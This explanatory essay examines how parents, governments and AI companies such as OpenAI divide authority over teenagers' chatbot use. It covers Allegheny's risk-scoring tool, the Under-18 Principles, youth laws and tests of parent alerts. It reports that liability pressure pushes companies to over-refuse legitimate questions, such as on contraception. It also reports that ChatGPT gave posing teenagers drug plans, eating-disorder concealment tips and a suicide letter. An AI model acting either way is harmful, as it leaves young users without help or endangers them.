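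He is equally wary of outsiders who want to rescue children from their parents' way of life. Canada once took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools to change how they lived and thought, and the harm lasted for generations. A technology company that thinks it knows better than religious families should keep that history in mind, though answering a teenager's question is a far smaller intrusion.

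### Whether parents' wishes count for anything on their own

*Clarifying Parens Patriae* (Dwyer, 2025) begins with the state's duty to protect people who cannot decide for themselves, a role courts call *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". Dwyer argues that a state acting in this role must serve only the person it is protecting. In his account, legal systems delegate decisions about children to parents, and children may have a right to parents with substantial authority, but it does not follow that parents have any right to that authority for their own sake.

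The argument relies on a comparison with adults. A competent adult with diabetes decides for himself whether to take insulin, and a liberal state would not force him to just to please his family. Someone else has to decide for a diabetic child, but the decision is still about the child's own life. Her parents' religious objection to insulin should therefore carry no more weight than a relative's objection would in the adult's case. Dwyer also imagines a woman who wants her incompetent father to live in a care home run by her new religion because she believes his salvation depends on it. On Dwyer's view, her anguish, though real, gives her no claim over where he lives.

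Strauss replies that children are equal members of society and cannot always come first. When public schools reopened during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to consider teachers' welfare too. Dwyer could answer that this was a decision about a public service, not about one child's private life. That answer works well for a decision about a child's insulin, but less well when a mother moves the family for a better job, because that decision is also about her life.

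If Dwyer is right, a guardian AI should treat a parent's instruction only as evidence of what is good for the child. That evidence will often be good, as when a father says that frightening stories keep his daughter awake, and a company that has never met her should be slow to think it knows better.

### When outsiders may overrule a parent

The *best interests standard* requires whoever decides for a child to choose what is best for that child. Under the *harm threshold*, outsiders may override parents only when the parents' choice risks serious harm. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema defended such a threshold in 2004 for cases in which parents refuse medical treatment. He also asked whether the harm was imminent, whether the refused treatment was necessary and effective, and whether a less intrusive option would work.

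Suppose that Leo, aged nine, has attention-deficit disorder and is falling behind at school. His doctor correctly expects medication to help with little risk, but his parents want to try a year of behavioural training first. A court applying the best interests standard would order the medication. A court applying the harm threshold would let the parents' decision stand, because a slow year at school is a real loss but not a serious harm. If Leo had type 1 diabetes and his parents refused insulin, both standards would support overruling them.

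*To Whom Do Children Belong?* (Lantos, 2017) criticizes both the best-interests standard and the harm threshold. Taken literally, the best-interests standard ignores the rest of the family, and no parent could meet it. The harm threshold seems to leave children "at the mercy of mediocre or even moderately malevolent parents". Neither standard gives a clear answer until somebody applies it to a particular case, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

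A sensible compromise is to use the standards for different purposes. Best interests can guide Leo's parents and their doctor's advice, while the harm threshold limits when a court may force the parents to follow that advice. Similarly, a chatbot that the parents consult can tell them that the evidence favours medication and leave the choice to them. It would need much stronger grounds to act without their knowledge.

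The US Supreme Court has set the limits of parental authority in different places. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Court upheld the conviction of a guardian who had let a nine-year-old girl offer religious magazines on the street. In *Yoder*, it sided with the Amish parents. Strauss thinks that was a mistake, arguing that only the political community may decide what education children need to take part in it as equals. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court ruled 6–3 that a Maryland school board must let religious parents take their children out of lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters while their lawsuit continued.

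These rulings limit what governments may do. They do not require a private company to offer any particular parental setting, so Mira's parents could not use *Mahmoud* to force a company to block a topic in its chatbot. They would have a better argument against a public school that required her to use the chatbot and refused to excuse her.

### A threshold applied by machine

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helps decide which families cross a threshold of this kind. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns hundreds of pieces of government data into a risk score, and hotline staff then decide whether to investigate. The tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*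 (2019). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

Officials decide which children enter foster care, so a model trained on past placements learns which families those officials chose to separate. If they removed children more readily from poor homes, the model will tend to rate poor homes as more dangerous. The data can make this worse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a tool built on 21 linked data sources, including publicly funded mental health care, drug treatment and jail bookings. A father treated through a public programme appears in these records, while one who pays a private clinic may not. The paper cites critics who say that using these programmes is more a sign of poverty than of danger. The tool's creators say that such data may be justifiable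 because they make predictions more accurate.

Past contact with the agency can also raise a family's later scores. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a similar Colorado tool that got most of its predictive power from the household's earlier involvement with child protective services. One investigation could therefore make another more likely, even if the first found little.

Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a description of the tool's second version, explains why the developers chose to predict foster placements instead of repeat reports. A high score for repeat reports could reflect a custody dispute in which people keep calling about the same issue. Initial reports are also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so predicting repeat reports tends to over-represent Black children. Placement may be the better target, but it does not measure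 harm directly, because harm can go unnoticed and officials can remove a child who would have been safe at home. The county's current web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nevertheless says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

The tool is also poorly matched to hotline work because it uses foster care as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment, while staff concentrate on whether the child is safe now (*AI Mismatches*, 2025). For example, a toddler left alone tonight may need immediate help even if the family's score is low.

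The tool is moderately accurate. *Better Together?* cites an area under the curve of 0.72, where chance would give 0.5. The county commissioned Stanford University to independently evaluate the first version. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, the evaluators found that decisions became more accurate for children whom staff chose to investigate, and may have become slightly less accurate for those they did not. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reports no significant change in consistency across 11 regular call screeners. The evaluators warned that some of their comparisons, such as those by race, probably involved too few cases to detect a change.

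Staff have been an important check on algorithmic tools. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which staff reduced the racial bias in a tool's recommendations by overriding mistakes. Another study it cites found that screeners knew so little about how the tool worked that they made a game of trying to find out. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. They thought the algorithm relied too heavily on history and lacked context.

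Allegheny County still uses its tool and has helped other places that are considering one. But PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reports that Oregon replaced a tool inspired by Allegheny's after a US senator raised concerns about racial bias.

A guardian AI trained on conversations that a company's moderators had reported would have the same problem. If those moderators treated quarrels about religion as signs of abuse, or overlooked abuse in articulate families, the system could learn to do the same. Using an uncertain score to offer help is safer than using it to trigger an investigation. *AI Mismatches* makes this comparison with Hello Baby, another Allegheny model, which identifies families with newborns who might benefit most from extra support. Moderate accuracy is enough for that purpose, because a mistake is much less likely to break up a family.

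### Handing authority to a company's product

Parents already delegate a lot. A babysitter enforces bedtime, and a swimming teacher decides when a child is ready for deep water. A chatbot can enforce a bedtime too, but a busy parent might also leave it to make decisions that are much closer to raising the child, such as which ambitions to encourage, how to talk about God, or when a friendship has become unhealthy.

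Strauss did not write about AI, but he considers similar replacements for parents, such as the director of an orphanage with fifty children. However loving, the director must treat them all by impersonal rules and cannot take up any one child's point of view. A company that serves millions of teenagers seems far less able to do so. A chatbot can, however, give one child an hour without taking it from another, and may remember more about her than a tired parent does. But the company still writes general rules for all these children and can change those rules overnight.

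Strauss also asks why paid experts should not raise children. He accepts that paid caregivers can care sincerely, but he thinks anyone who chooses a child's ends must be exceptionally loyal to her, and intimate caregivers are most likely to be. A company also has to serve other customers and make a profit for its owners. A system that served one child and earned nothing from keeping her online could reduce this problem, but Strauss would still ask who gave it authority over her. The law makes parents answerable for a child and can replace them if they fail, but it has given no product that role.

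Parents can hand over the enforcement of a rule, but they remain responsible for choosing it and for noticing when it no longer suits the child. A "family values" setting would not meet this condition if the company chose the values. Brighouse and Swift's account adds a more personal reason for parents to keep this role. If children need to see their parents exercising judgement, a mother who answers every request with "ask the app" is withholding part of what her son needs from her.

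### Refusing a parent's instruction

Strauss notes that when a girl is playing at a friend's house, the friend's parents have no power to extend her curfew. A chatbot is in a similar position and should keep to a parent's reasonable limits even if its developer would have chosen different ones. But the friend's parents may refuse some requests. If the girl's mother asked them to tell the girl that her absent father was dead, they could say no without taking over her upbringing.

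The harm threshold applies when outsiders override a parent, for instance by treating a child against the parent's decision. Refusing to take part needs less justification, because the parent can still act in other ways. But if most families use chatbots from a few companies, a refusal by those companies can restrict parents almost as much as a law. The companies should therefore refuse only for reasons that families with very different beliefs could accept, such as honesty and the child's safety, and should tell parents what they will refuse before parents choose the product. Pretending to follow a setting while ignoring it would deceive a parent who relies on it.

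| Parent's instruction | Suggested response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No chats after nine | Follow it, except in an emergency | It is an ordinary household rule |
| Explain our faith when religion comes up | Follow it, and say that this is the family's belief | Parents may offer their own values |
| Leave questions about sex to us | Follow it for a young child, but give a teenager health and safety information | A teenager may need the facts before she is ready to ask her parents |
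| Say that nobody who leaves our faith is ever happy | Refuse | It is false, and she may base a major decision on it |
| Never mention a child-abuse helpline | Refuse | It removes a protection against the parents themselves |

### When the parent is the danger

None of these accounts gives authority to a parent who abuses a child. A trustee who harms the person she is supposed to serve loses her discretion, and Strauss and Robinson both say that abusive or unfit parents can lose their rights. A guardian AI is in a difficult position because the person who controls its settings may be the one hurting the child. It also usually hears only one side, and children sometimes exaggerate or leave things out.

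Suppose a 13-year-old writes that his father beats him, and the father has told the chatbot to discourage talk about family matters. The chatbot should help without first deciding whether the story is true, because helping does the father very little harm if it is false. It should set the father's instruction aside, ask whether the boy is safe now, explain how to reach a child-abuse helpline or emergency services, and help him think of an adult he trusts. It should not tell the boy to talk to his father, as it might after an ordinary argument. It also should not send the father its usual alert, which could provoke another beating.

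Reporting the father to the authorities is a bigger step. It could protect the boy from serious harm, but it could also bring investigators to an innocent family, and the Allegheny tool shows how easily a system can flag a family as dangerous because of its circumstances. Trained people should make that decision, with more evidence than a score. The company still has to make such people available, because a chatbot that collects disclosures of abuse and passes them to nobody may leave a child believing he has already told someone who will act.

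### The request from Mira's parents

Mira's parents are not dangerous, and they may sincerely believe they are protecting the most important thing in her life. They can fairly ask the chatbot to explain their faith in its own terms, not to bring up leaving unless she does, and to suggest that Mira talk to them or to a religious teacher she likes. Noggle, Strauss and Robinson all give them good reason to want this.

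A complete block goes beyond what these accounts support. Brighouse and Swift, Noggle and Robinson all reject shutting a child off from other ideas, and Strauss says that parents must guide her as someone who will eventually make her own judgements. Dwyer would give no independent weight to the parents' distress at her questions. The company should therefore refuse to provide the block and tell the parents so before they rely on the product.

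The parents could answer that their daughter's salvation is at stake, and that no harm could be more serious. This is a powerful argument if their religion is true, which the company cannot determine. But devout parents of another faith could use the same argument to block discussion of the first family's religion, and the company could not satisfy both without keeping each group of children ignorant of the other's faith. The company can answer a 14-year-old honestly without deciding which religion is right.

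*Mahmoud* is a better comparison for the parents, since it lets families decline material they object to without proving it is harmful. But the children in that case were in elementary school and had lessons chosen by a public authority, whereas Mira is 14 and raised the question herself. Her parents can also opt out more easily, by not letting her use the chatbot. If Mira had a six-year-old brother, the chatbot could reasonably tell him that this was a question for his parents.

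The harm threshold also protects the parents. Blocking one topic in one chatbot probably does not put Mira at risk of serious harm if she can still use a library, attend school and talk to other people. A court would therefore have little reason to stop her parents from using another company's filter or taking the chatbot away. If they take it away, Mira will at least know and can ask them why, whereas she might never notice a chatbot quietly changing the subject.

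## Rules set by governments and AI companies

If Mira's parents look for another chatbot, the companies that make them will already have decided how to treat a 14-year-old. Governments have made some of these decisions too, including, in Australia, whether a 14-year-old may have a social media account. These rules apply even if nobody in the family has opened the settings menu, so they probably affect more children than anything a parent chooses.

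### OpenAI's order of priorities

In September 2025, Altman ranked safety above privacy and freedom for teenagers, but he still supported both of those values. He wanted conversations with AI to have legal protection like that given to conversations with doctors and lawyers. He also wanted adults to be able to use the product largely as they like, including for flirtatious talk if they ask for it. He conceded that "not everyone will agree" with this ranking and said the company had talked with experts before deciding.

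OpenAI ranks safety above privacy, but it still weighs one against the other. It does not let parents read their teenager's chats, although some parents would probably notice dangers that its software misses. A strict ranking would justify giving parents that access, because it would allow any loss of privacy for the slightest gain in safety. The published ranking does not show how much weight OpenAI gives to each.

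In December 2025, the company added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI bases them on four commitments:

- Safety comes first for teenagers, even at the expense of other goals.
- The model encourages offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- It treats teenagers as teenagers, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.
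- It sets clear expectations.

Encouraging offline relationships reflects a view of a good adolescence that most parents would share. Treating teenagers as teenagers is harder to apply. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told AP (2026) that it includes keeping them away from material they shouldn't see, but people disagree about what a 17-year-old shouldn't see. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, advises more protection for younger users, but the parental settings OpenAI describes are the same at 13 and 17.

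OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places the Under-18 Principles among the hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Mira therefore cannot turn off the principles by asking the chatbot to treat her as an adult, although anyone can change its tone by asking.

The rules went further with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Besides refusing romantic and sexual role play, OpenAI says, the model should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Parents have no setting that removes these rules. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explain what families can change:

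| Setting | Default | Teenager | Linked parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra filter for sensitive content | On | Cannot turn it off | May be able to turn it off |
| Use of chats to improve OpenAI's models | On | Cannot change it while linked | Can turn it off |
| Voice and image generation | On | Cannot change them while linked | Can turn them off |
| Saved memories | On in most places | Cannot change it while linked | Can turn it off |
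| Quiet Hours | Off | Cannot change them while linked | Can set them |
| Link between the accounts | None | Can invite, accept or unlink | Can invite, accept or unlink |

This gives the company more control than the parent in some ways. A 14-year-old can end her father's Quiet Hours by unlinking their accounts, though he is notified, but she cannot remove OpenAI's content filter, whether or not she has a linked parent. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if her parents are separated and disagree, the linked parent alone controls the settings.

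Putting safety first does not explain every default. OpenAI can use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models unless a parent objects. A teenager who writes about her parents' divorce then gives up some privacy without becoming any safer at the time. Using her conversations may help the company build safer models, but it could ask first.

For adults, OpenAI has moved towards stronger warnings against paternalism. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about the user's later view as the user's decision.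 This is good advice for teenagers too, but the Under-18 Principles add rules that apply whatever a teenager would think on reflection.

### How other companies divide the decisions

Companies disagree about whether teenagers should use their chatbots at all. The table gives the dates of recent rule changes because the rules often change again.

| Company | What the company decides | What a parent decides | What a teenager decides |
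|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teenagers get a separate version with fixed rules | Whether to relax one filter, limit features or set hours | Whether to link accounts and stay linked |
| Anthropic | Nobody under 18 may have an account for its chatbot, Claude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google | Under-18s get stricter content rules in Gemini | Whether a child under 13 may use it | Whether to use it, from 13 |
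| Meta | In January 2026, it announced a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters, but not to its general assistant | Under controls announced in October 2025, whether a teenager may chat one-to-one with characters once they return | Whether to use the assistant |
| Character.AI | In November 2025, it ended open-ended chats for under-18s | Nothing about those chats | Whether to use other features, such as interactive stories |

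A company may exclude teenagers because it thinks chatbots harm them, or because it wants to avoid the cost and legal risk of serving them. Only the first reason is paternalistic. Either way, a 17-year-old whose mother thinks Claude would help with his chemistry cannot have an account, even if he is mature and she gives permission. OpenAI and Google let families decide more, but only within limits that the companies set.

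Courts can also change these rules. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots. Such an order puts a duty on the company, and parents and teenagers gain control only if the new safeguards provide it.

### What the law gives to parents and children

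Of the main legal documents, the UN children's rights committee's General Comment No. 25 (2021) does the most for children. It clearly asks governments to involve children when they make laws and services for the digital world, and the committee itself consulted about 700 children in 28 countries. Bagattini complains, however, that it is vague about how to settle conflicts between rights. The comment also says that online counselling and preventive services should not have to obtain a parent's consent before helping a child, so Mira could write to an eating-disorder counselling service by herself. But it is guidance for governments and does not directly bind companies.

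The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also give children some control. They explain how online platforms can protect minors as required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. The Commission recommends that children's accounts be private by default, that children can block or mute anyone, and that nobody can add them to a group without their agreement. It also recommends that platforms turn off features that prolong use, such as autoplay, unless the child turns them on. It says parental controls should add to these protections, not replace them. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Act.

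Privacy laws more often give power to parents. In the United States, online services generally need a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. In the EU, a service that relies on consent to process personal data must get it from a parent if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A 2024 New York law requires a parent's consent before a platform can give anyone under 18 a feed based on their data, even if the minor understands how the feed works.

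Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account, even if a parent consents. The duty took effect in December 2025. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while parents and children face no penalty. The Act covers services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with each other, so it generally does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time.

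One reason to apply such a rule even when parents disagree with it is that a parent who keeps a girl off a social network all her friends use also cuts her off from them. Most parents might prefer that nobody in the class had an account, yet each might give in. Letting parents consent to an account would bring back that pressure. This argument is much weaker for chatbots, because a girl can use or do without one whatever her friends do. Even for social media, the rule harms a lonely 15-year-old whose only friends are online, and neither he nor his parents can ask for an exemption.

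California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law otherwise gives parents and children little control, because it doesn't require parental settings or let children choose which protections apply. The month he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

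OpenAI also tries to influence the law. Its 2026 paper, *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, asks European lawmakers to require child-safety policies, parental controls and default alerts to linked parents when a teenager expresses suicidal intent. These proposals would mostly give parents more power. They would also require little change from OpenAI, because ChatGPT already has most of these features. The blueprint also asks for a clear legal distinction between AI tools for learning and productivity and other digital services. This could keep rules like Australia's from spreading to chatbots, which may be sensible but would also benefit OpenAI.

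### The case for common rules

Rules that apply to everyone protect children whose parents haven't set up parental controls. In WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, O'Leary says that ChatGPT for Teens should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". This matters because the parent and the teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and a father who works nights and finds the settings confusing may never do it. A child also can't rely on parental settings if the parent is the danger.

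Children in very different homes also face many of the same dangers. AP describes 2025 research in which a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them about the risks, but then gave detailed plans for using drugs, explained how to conceal an eating disorder, and wrote a suicide letter to their parents. Parents should not have to anticipate each of these responses and ask the company to prevent it.

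A company cannot avoid value judgements. A chatbot used by millions of families has to respond somehow when nobody has instructed it, and always obeying the parent would favour parents over children. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would not remove this problem, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. It also argues that written rules let outsiders tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or intended, and says that public criticism has led to many changes. These are good reasons to publish the rules, and a parent who dislikes a published rule can at least object to it or choose another product.

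But the case for common rules is much stronger for some rules than for others. Under the minimum list in OpenAI's blueprint, AI systems must not encourage suicide, help with dangerous stunts, rate a teenager's appearance or coach restrictive diets. Parents of nearly every faith and political view would accept these rules. The list also prohibits systems from encouraging teenagers to keep secrets from trusted adults. In December 2025, OpenAI had mentioned only secrets about unsafe behaviour, but the blueprint omits that limit.

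Suppose a gay 15-year-old boy fears that his father would throw him out for being gay, and asks a chatbot whether he can wait before telling him. A sensible adult would say he can take his time, and might suggest that he first talk to an aunt or a teacher he trusts. A chatbot could give the same answer under the narrower wording, but under the broader one it might treat that answer as encouraging him to keep a secret. OpenAI could reply that this father is not a trusted adult, but the chatbot would have to work that out from a short conversation, and a cautious company may prefer that it not try.

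### Liability and revenue

Companies have their own reasons to prefer some rules to others. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users. OpenAI also says that legal and communications staff help shape the document. This is reasonable, since a company that ignored the law would be a worse guardian, and the threat of lawsuits is one way society makes companies careful.

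However, liability distorts a company's view of harm. If a chatbot tells a girl how to starve herself, her parents may sue and newspapers may report it. If it refuses to explain contraception to her, she may become pregnant without anyone connecting the pregnancy to the refusal. A company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore refuse too much, particularly on subjects like sex and religion, where an answer may anger parents.

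Revenue can push companies the other way. A teenager who likes ChatGPT at 15 may pay for it at 20, and one who finds it too strict can use a competitor's chatbot. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teenage version proves OpenAI knows its ordinary chatbot is harmful, knows how to make it less so, and profits from the harm. This goes too far, because something can be bad for a 13-year-old and harmless to most adults, so protecting teenagers from it doesn't amount to admitting that it harms everyone else. But if encouraging emotional dependence is bad for a 17-year-old, OpenAI should explain why it would be acceptable for an 18-year-old.

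OpenAI has some answers to the charge that it puts revenue first. In its Model Spec, it commits to training models for the benefit of users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI also says it shows teenagers no advertisements, while adults on its free and Go plans may see them. Giving up this income is better evidence than a statement of principle. But the company says only that it does not "currently" show teenagers ads, and outsiders cannot easily check what it trains its models to do.

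*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that experts say the company must show it can be trusted before products like this are accepted without close scrutiny. Two months later, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Poor test results weaken the company's claim that families can leave safety to it, though they do not show that it chose the wrong values.

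### One outlook for millions of families

Even a company with no financial interest would have to explain why its moral views should govern other people's children. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem for AI systems that try to help people live well. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They warn that a system with hidden moral assumptions can push its users towards a narrow set of values in the name of benevolence.

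Much of ChatGPT for Teens is imposed in this sense, since teenagers cannot leave it until they are 18 and its rules apply whether or not a parent has agreed to them. Laukkonen and colleagues do not discuss children. A company cannot wait for a suicidal 13-year-old's consent before refusing to describe suicide methods. But many of the rules cover less urgent matters, where asking for consent is practical. A student can choose his own Study Hours, and a company could ask him how often he wants a reminder to take a break.

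OpenAI says that it does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore tries to keep the hard rules few and to let users change the rest. This is a fair answer for adults. It works less well for teenagers, because OpenAI has already decided for all of them that flirtatious talk is unsuitable and that a story should not depict suicide, which are moral decisions even if they are good ones.

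The problem grows if every product has the same rules. OpenAI offers its policies for teenagers to other developers and wants European law to set a similar minimum. This could protect children who use small apps with weak safeguards, but it would also leave families who disagree with OpenAI fewer alternatives. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many legitimate centres of oversight to a single "moral chokepoint". For instance, governments could set a short list of prohibitions, while schools, parents' groups and youth organisations each wrote their own rules for everything else. A group might misuse this freedom to hide the outside world from its children, so the limits on what parents may ask would have to apply to groups too.

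Some political philosophers ask whether people can challenge the power others hold over them, as well as whether that power is used well. They consider a person unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if the other person is kind and rarely does so. They call the absence of such power *non-domination*, and they don't count power as domination if it is bound by rules and open to challenge.

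OpenAI partly meets this standard, since it publishes its rules and lets adults it mistakes for teenagers prove their age. But it can rewrite the rules whenever it likes. A 16-year-old who thinks a refusal was unfair can click the thumbs-down icon, but OpenAI mentions no independent reviewer for her complaint. A regulator or ombudsman who could hear such complaints would make the company's power easier to accept, even if most of the rules stayed the same.

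### How much say children had

Teenagers have the least influence over these rules, though they are the ones who have to follow them. In its December 2025 account of the Under-18 Principles, OpenAI says it showed them to outside experts before publication, including the American Psychological Association. It also mentions a council of experts on well-being and a network of physicians, but no teenagers. In July 2026, OpenAI said in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it worked closely with teenagers, parents and educators. It did not say how it chose the teenagers, what they objected to, or whether any rule changed as a result.

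Experts know more than most teenagers about eating disorders and suicide, but less about what it is like to receive the same helpline number for the fifth time or to have a chatbot treat a gloomy poem as an emergency. A teenager could point out that such a response makes her less likely to mention a real problem. On Brighouse's view, a child can have a consultative voice without having the final say. Listening to her would require the company to publish the main objections and answer them, as governments often do when they consult the public on a new law.

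### OpenAI's argument for access

OpenAI also presents itself as defending teenagers' interests against people who would keep them away from AI. It compares waiting until 18 to use AI with asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until adulthood, which it says would have left them unprepared for the world they entered. It reports that in a single week, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. In its European blueprint, OpenAI says that access to safe and trustworthy AI should be seen as a right. It also says that AI is a tool for learning and creating, whereas social media was designed to capture attention.

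The figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers teenagers who already use the product, and "information" is a category so broad that it might include a question about calories. It also does not show that they learned anything, or that their other uses of ChatGPT that week were good for them. The contrast with social media is only partly convincing, because AP reports that teenagers use chatbots for companionship as well as schoolwork.

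The argument is still serious. OpenAI quotes Racquel Gibson, a mathematics teacher in Miami, who points out that not every student has someone at home who can help with homework. It also describes Crystal Yang, a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to help develop a platform of audio games for blind students. The company chose its best examples, but a complete ban would stop these uses along with the harmful ones. Children who have no tutor and no educated parent to ask would probably lose the most.

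Critics can accept all of this and still say that the product is not ready. The Youth AI Safety Institute asks OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer a safe version, not to bar them permanently. OpenAI could answer that many of them would lie about their age or switch to a chatbot with no protections. That is likely, so it is fair to compare ChatGPT for Teens with whatever teenagers would use instead. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to be frank about what its protections miss, because a mother who trusts a faulty teenage version may watch her daughter less closely than one who knows that her daughter is using an unprotected chatbot.

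## Monitoring children and alerting parents

Parents who link their account to a teenager's usually want to know if something is badly wrong. OpenAI does not let them read the conversations, so they depend on the company to notice danger and alert them. Whether this protects the child depends on how well the company recognises danger and how the parent responds.

### From a message to an alert

Suppose a 15-year-old boy, whose account is linked to his mother's, writes that he has been thinking about ending his life. OpenAI's software checks his messages for signs that he might harm himself. A small team of specially trained people reviews any messages it flags and contacts his mother if they show signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Przedstawiamy kontrolę rodzicielską* (2025), the Polish edition of its announcement of parental controls. OpenAI now has reviewers check for possible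 eating disorders in the same way, but only in ordinary chats, not in its separate tools for longer tasks and coding.

If the reviewers decide to notify his mother, she gets an email, text message or phone notification that briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of support. It includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not give her a transcript if she asks. The company advises her to ask about his immediate safety, listen without judgement, and help him contact someone he trusts, a professional or a helpline. She might follow this advice, or she might shout at him and take his phone away.

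An OpenAI representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company had committed to sending these alerts in less than an hour. But OpenAI's help page cautions that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

None of this happens unless the family has linked its accounts. Semafor reports that Meta has also announced alerts about self-harm, but points out that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age and connect a parent. A teenager who wants to hide his state of mind can also stop the alerts by unlinking the accounts. His parents would learn that he had unlinked them, but might get no other warning.

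### Alerts about violence

In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes OpenAI's published example, in which the parent first sees an alert about an "important update" to the child's account and can tap through to a message saying that OpenAI has deactivated the account under its policy on acts of violence. Engadget connects the change to criticism of OpenAI after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had banned the suspect's account without telling the authorities, and Altman later apologised.

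OpenAI says these notices are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. These exclusions are sensible because teenagers write a lot of violent stories and say a lot of angry things. But someone still has to distinguish a story about a school shooting from a plan for one, and OpenAI says only that its review process for banned accounts "may differ" from the one for self-harm.

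The notice also gives parents little information. OpenAI presents the approach as a way to alert parents to something serious while respecting teenagers' privacy, and it consulted Moonshot, a company that works to prevent online violence. However, a father who reads that his son broke a rule about violence does not learn whether the boy threatened a particular classmate. A vague message is often enough for a concern about self-harm, since the parent can ask the child. The case for sharing details is much stronger when another person may be in danger, because the parent needs to know who that person is.

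### The Common Sense Media assessment

The most thorough outside test of these alerts is the October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August and half after, using the same prompts and kinds of accounts both times to see what the launch had changed.

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They then played four invented teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. One was a 17-year-old who had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and mentioned fainting and heart palpitations. Every conversation included explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

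The rest of the testing lasted for weeks and produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Two alerts came, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious. Two more alerts came, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and no more alerts came as the disclosures continued.

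The Institute infers that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages and not on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would be poorly protected. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because it rests on four alerts and the accounts differed in more than their history. The new accounts were free, and the ones that produced alerts were paid. The finding that explicit conversations on new accounts produced no alerts is better supported, although OpenAI's objection about timing applies to it.

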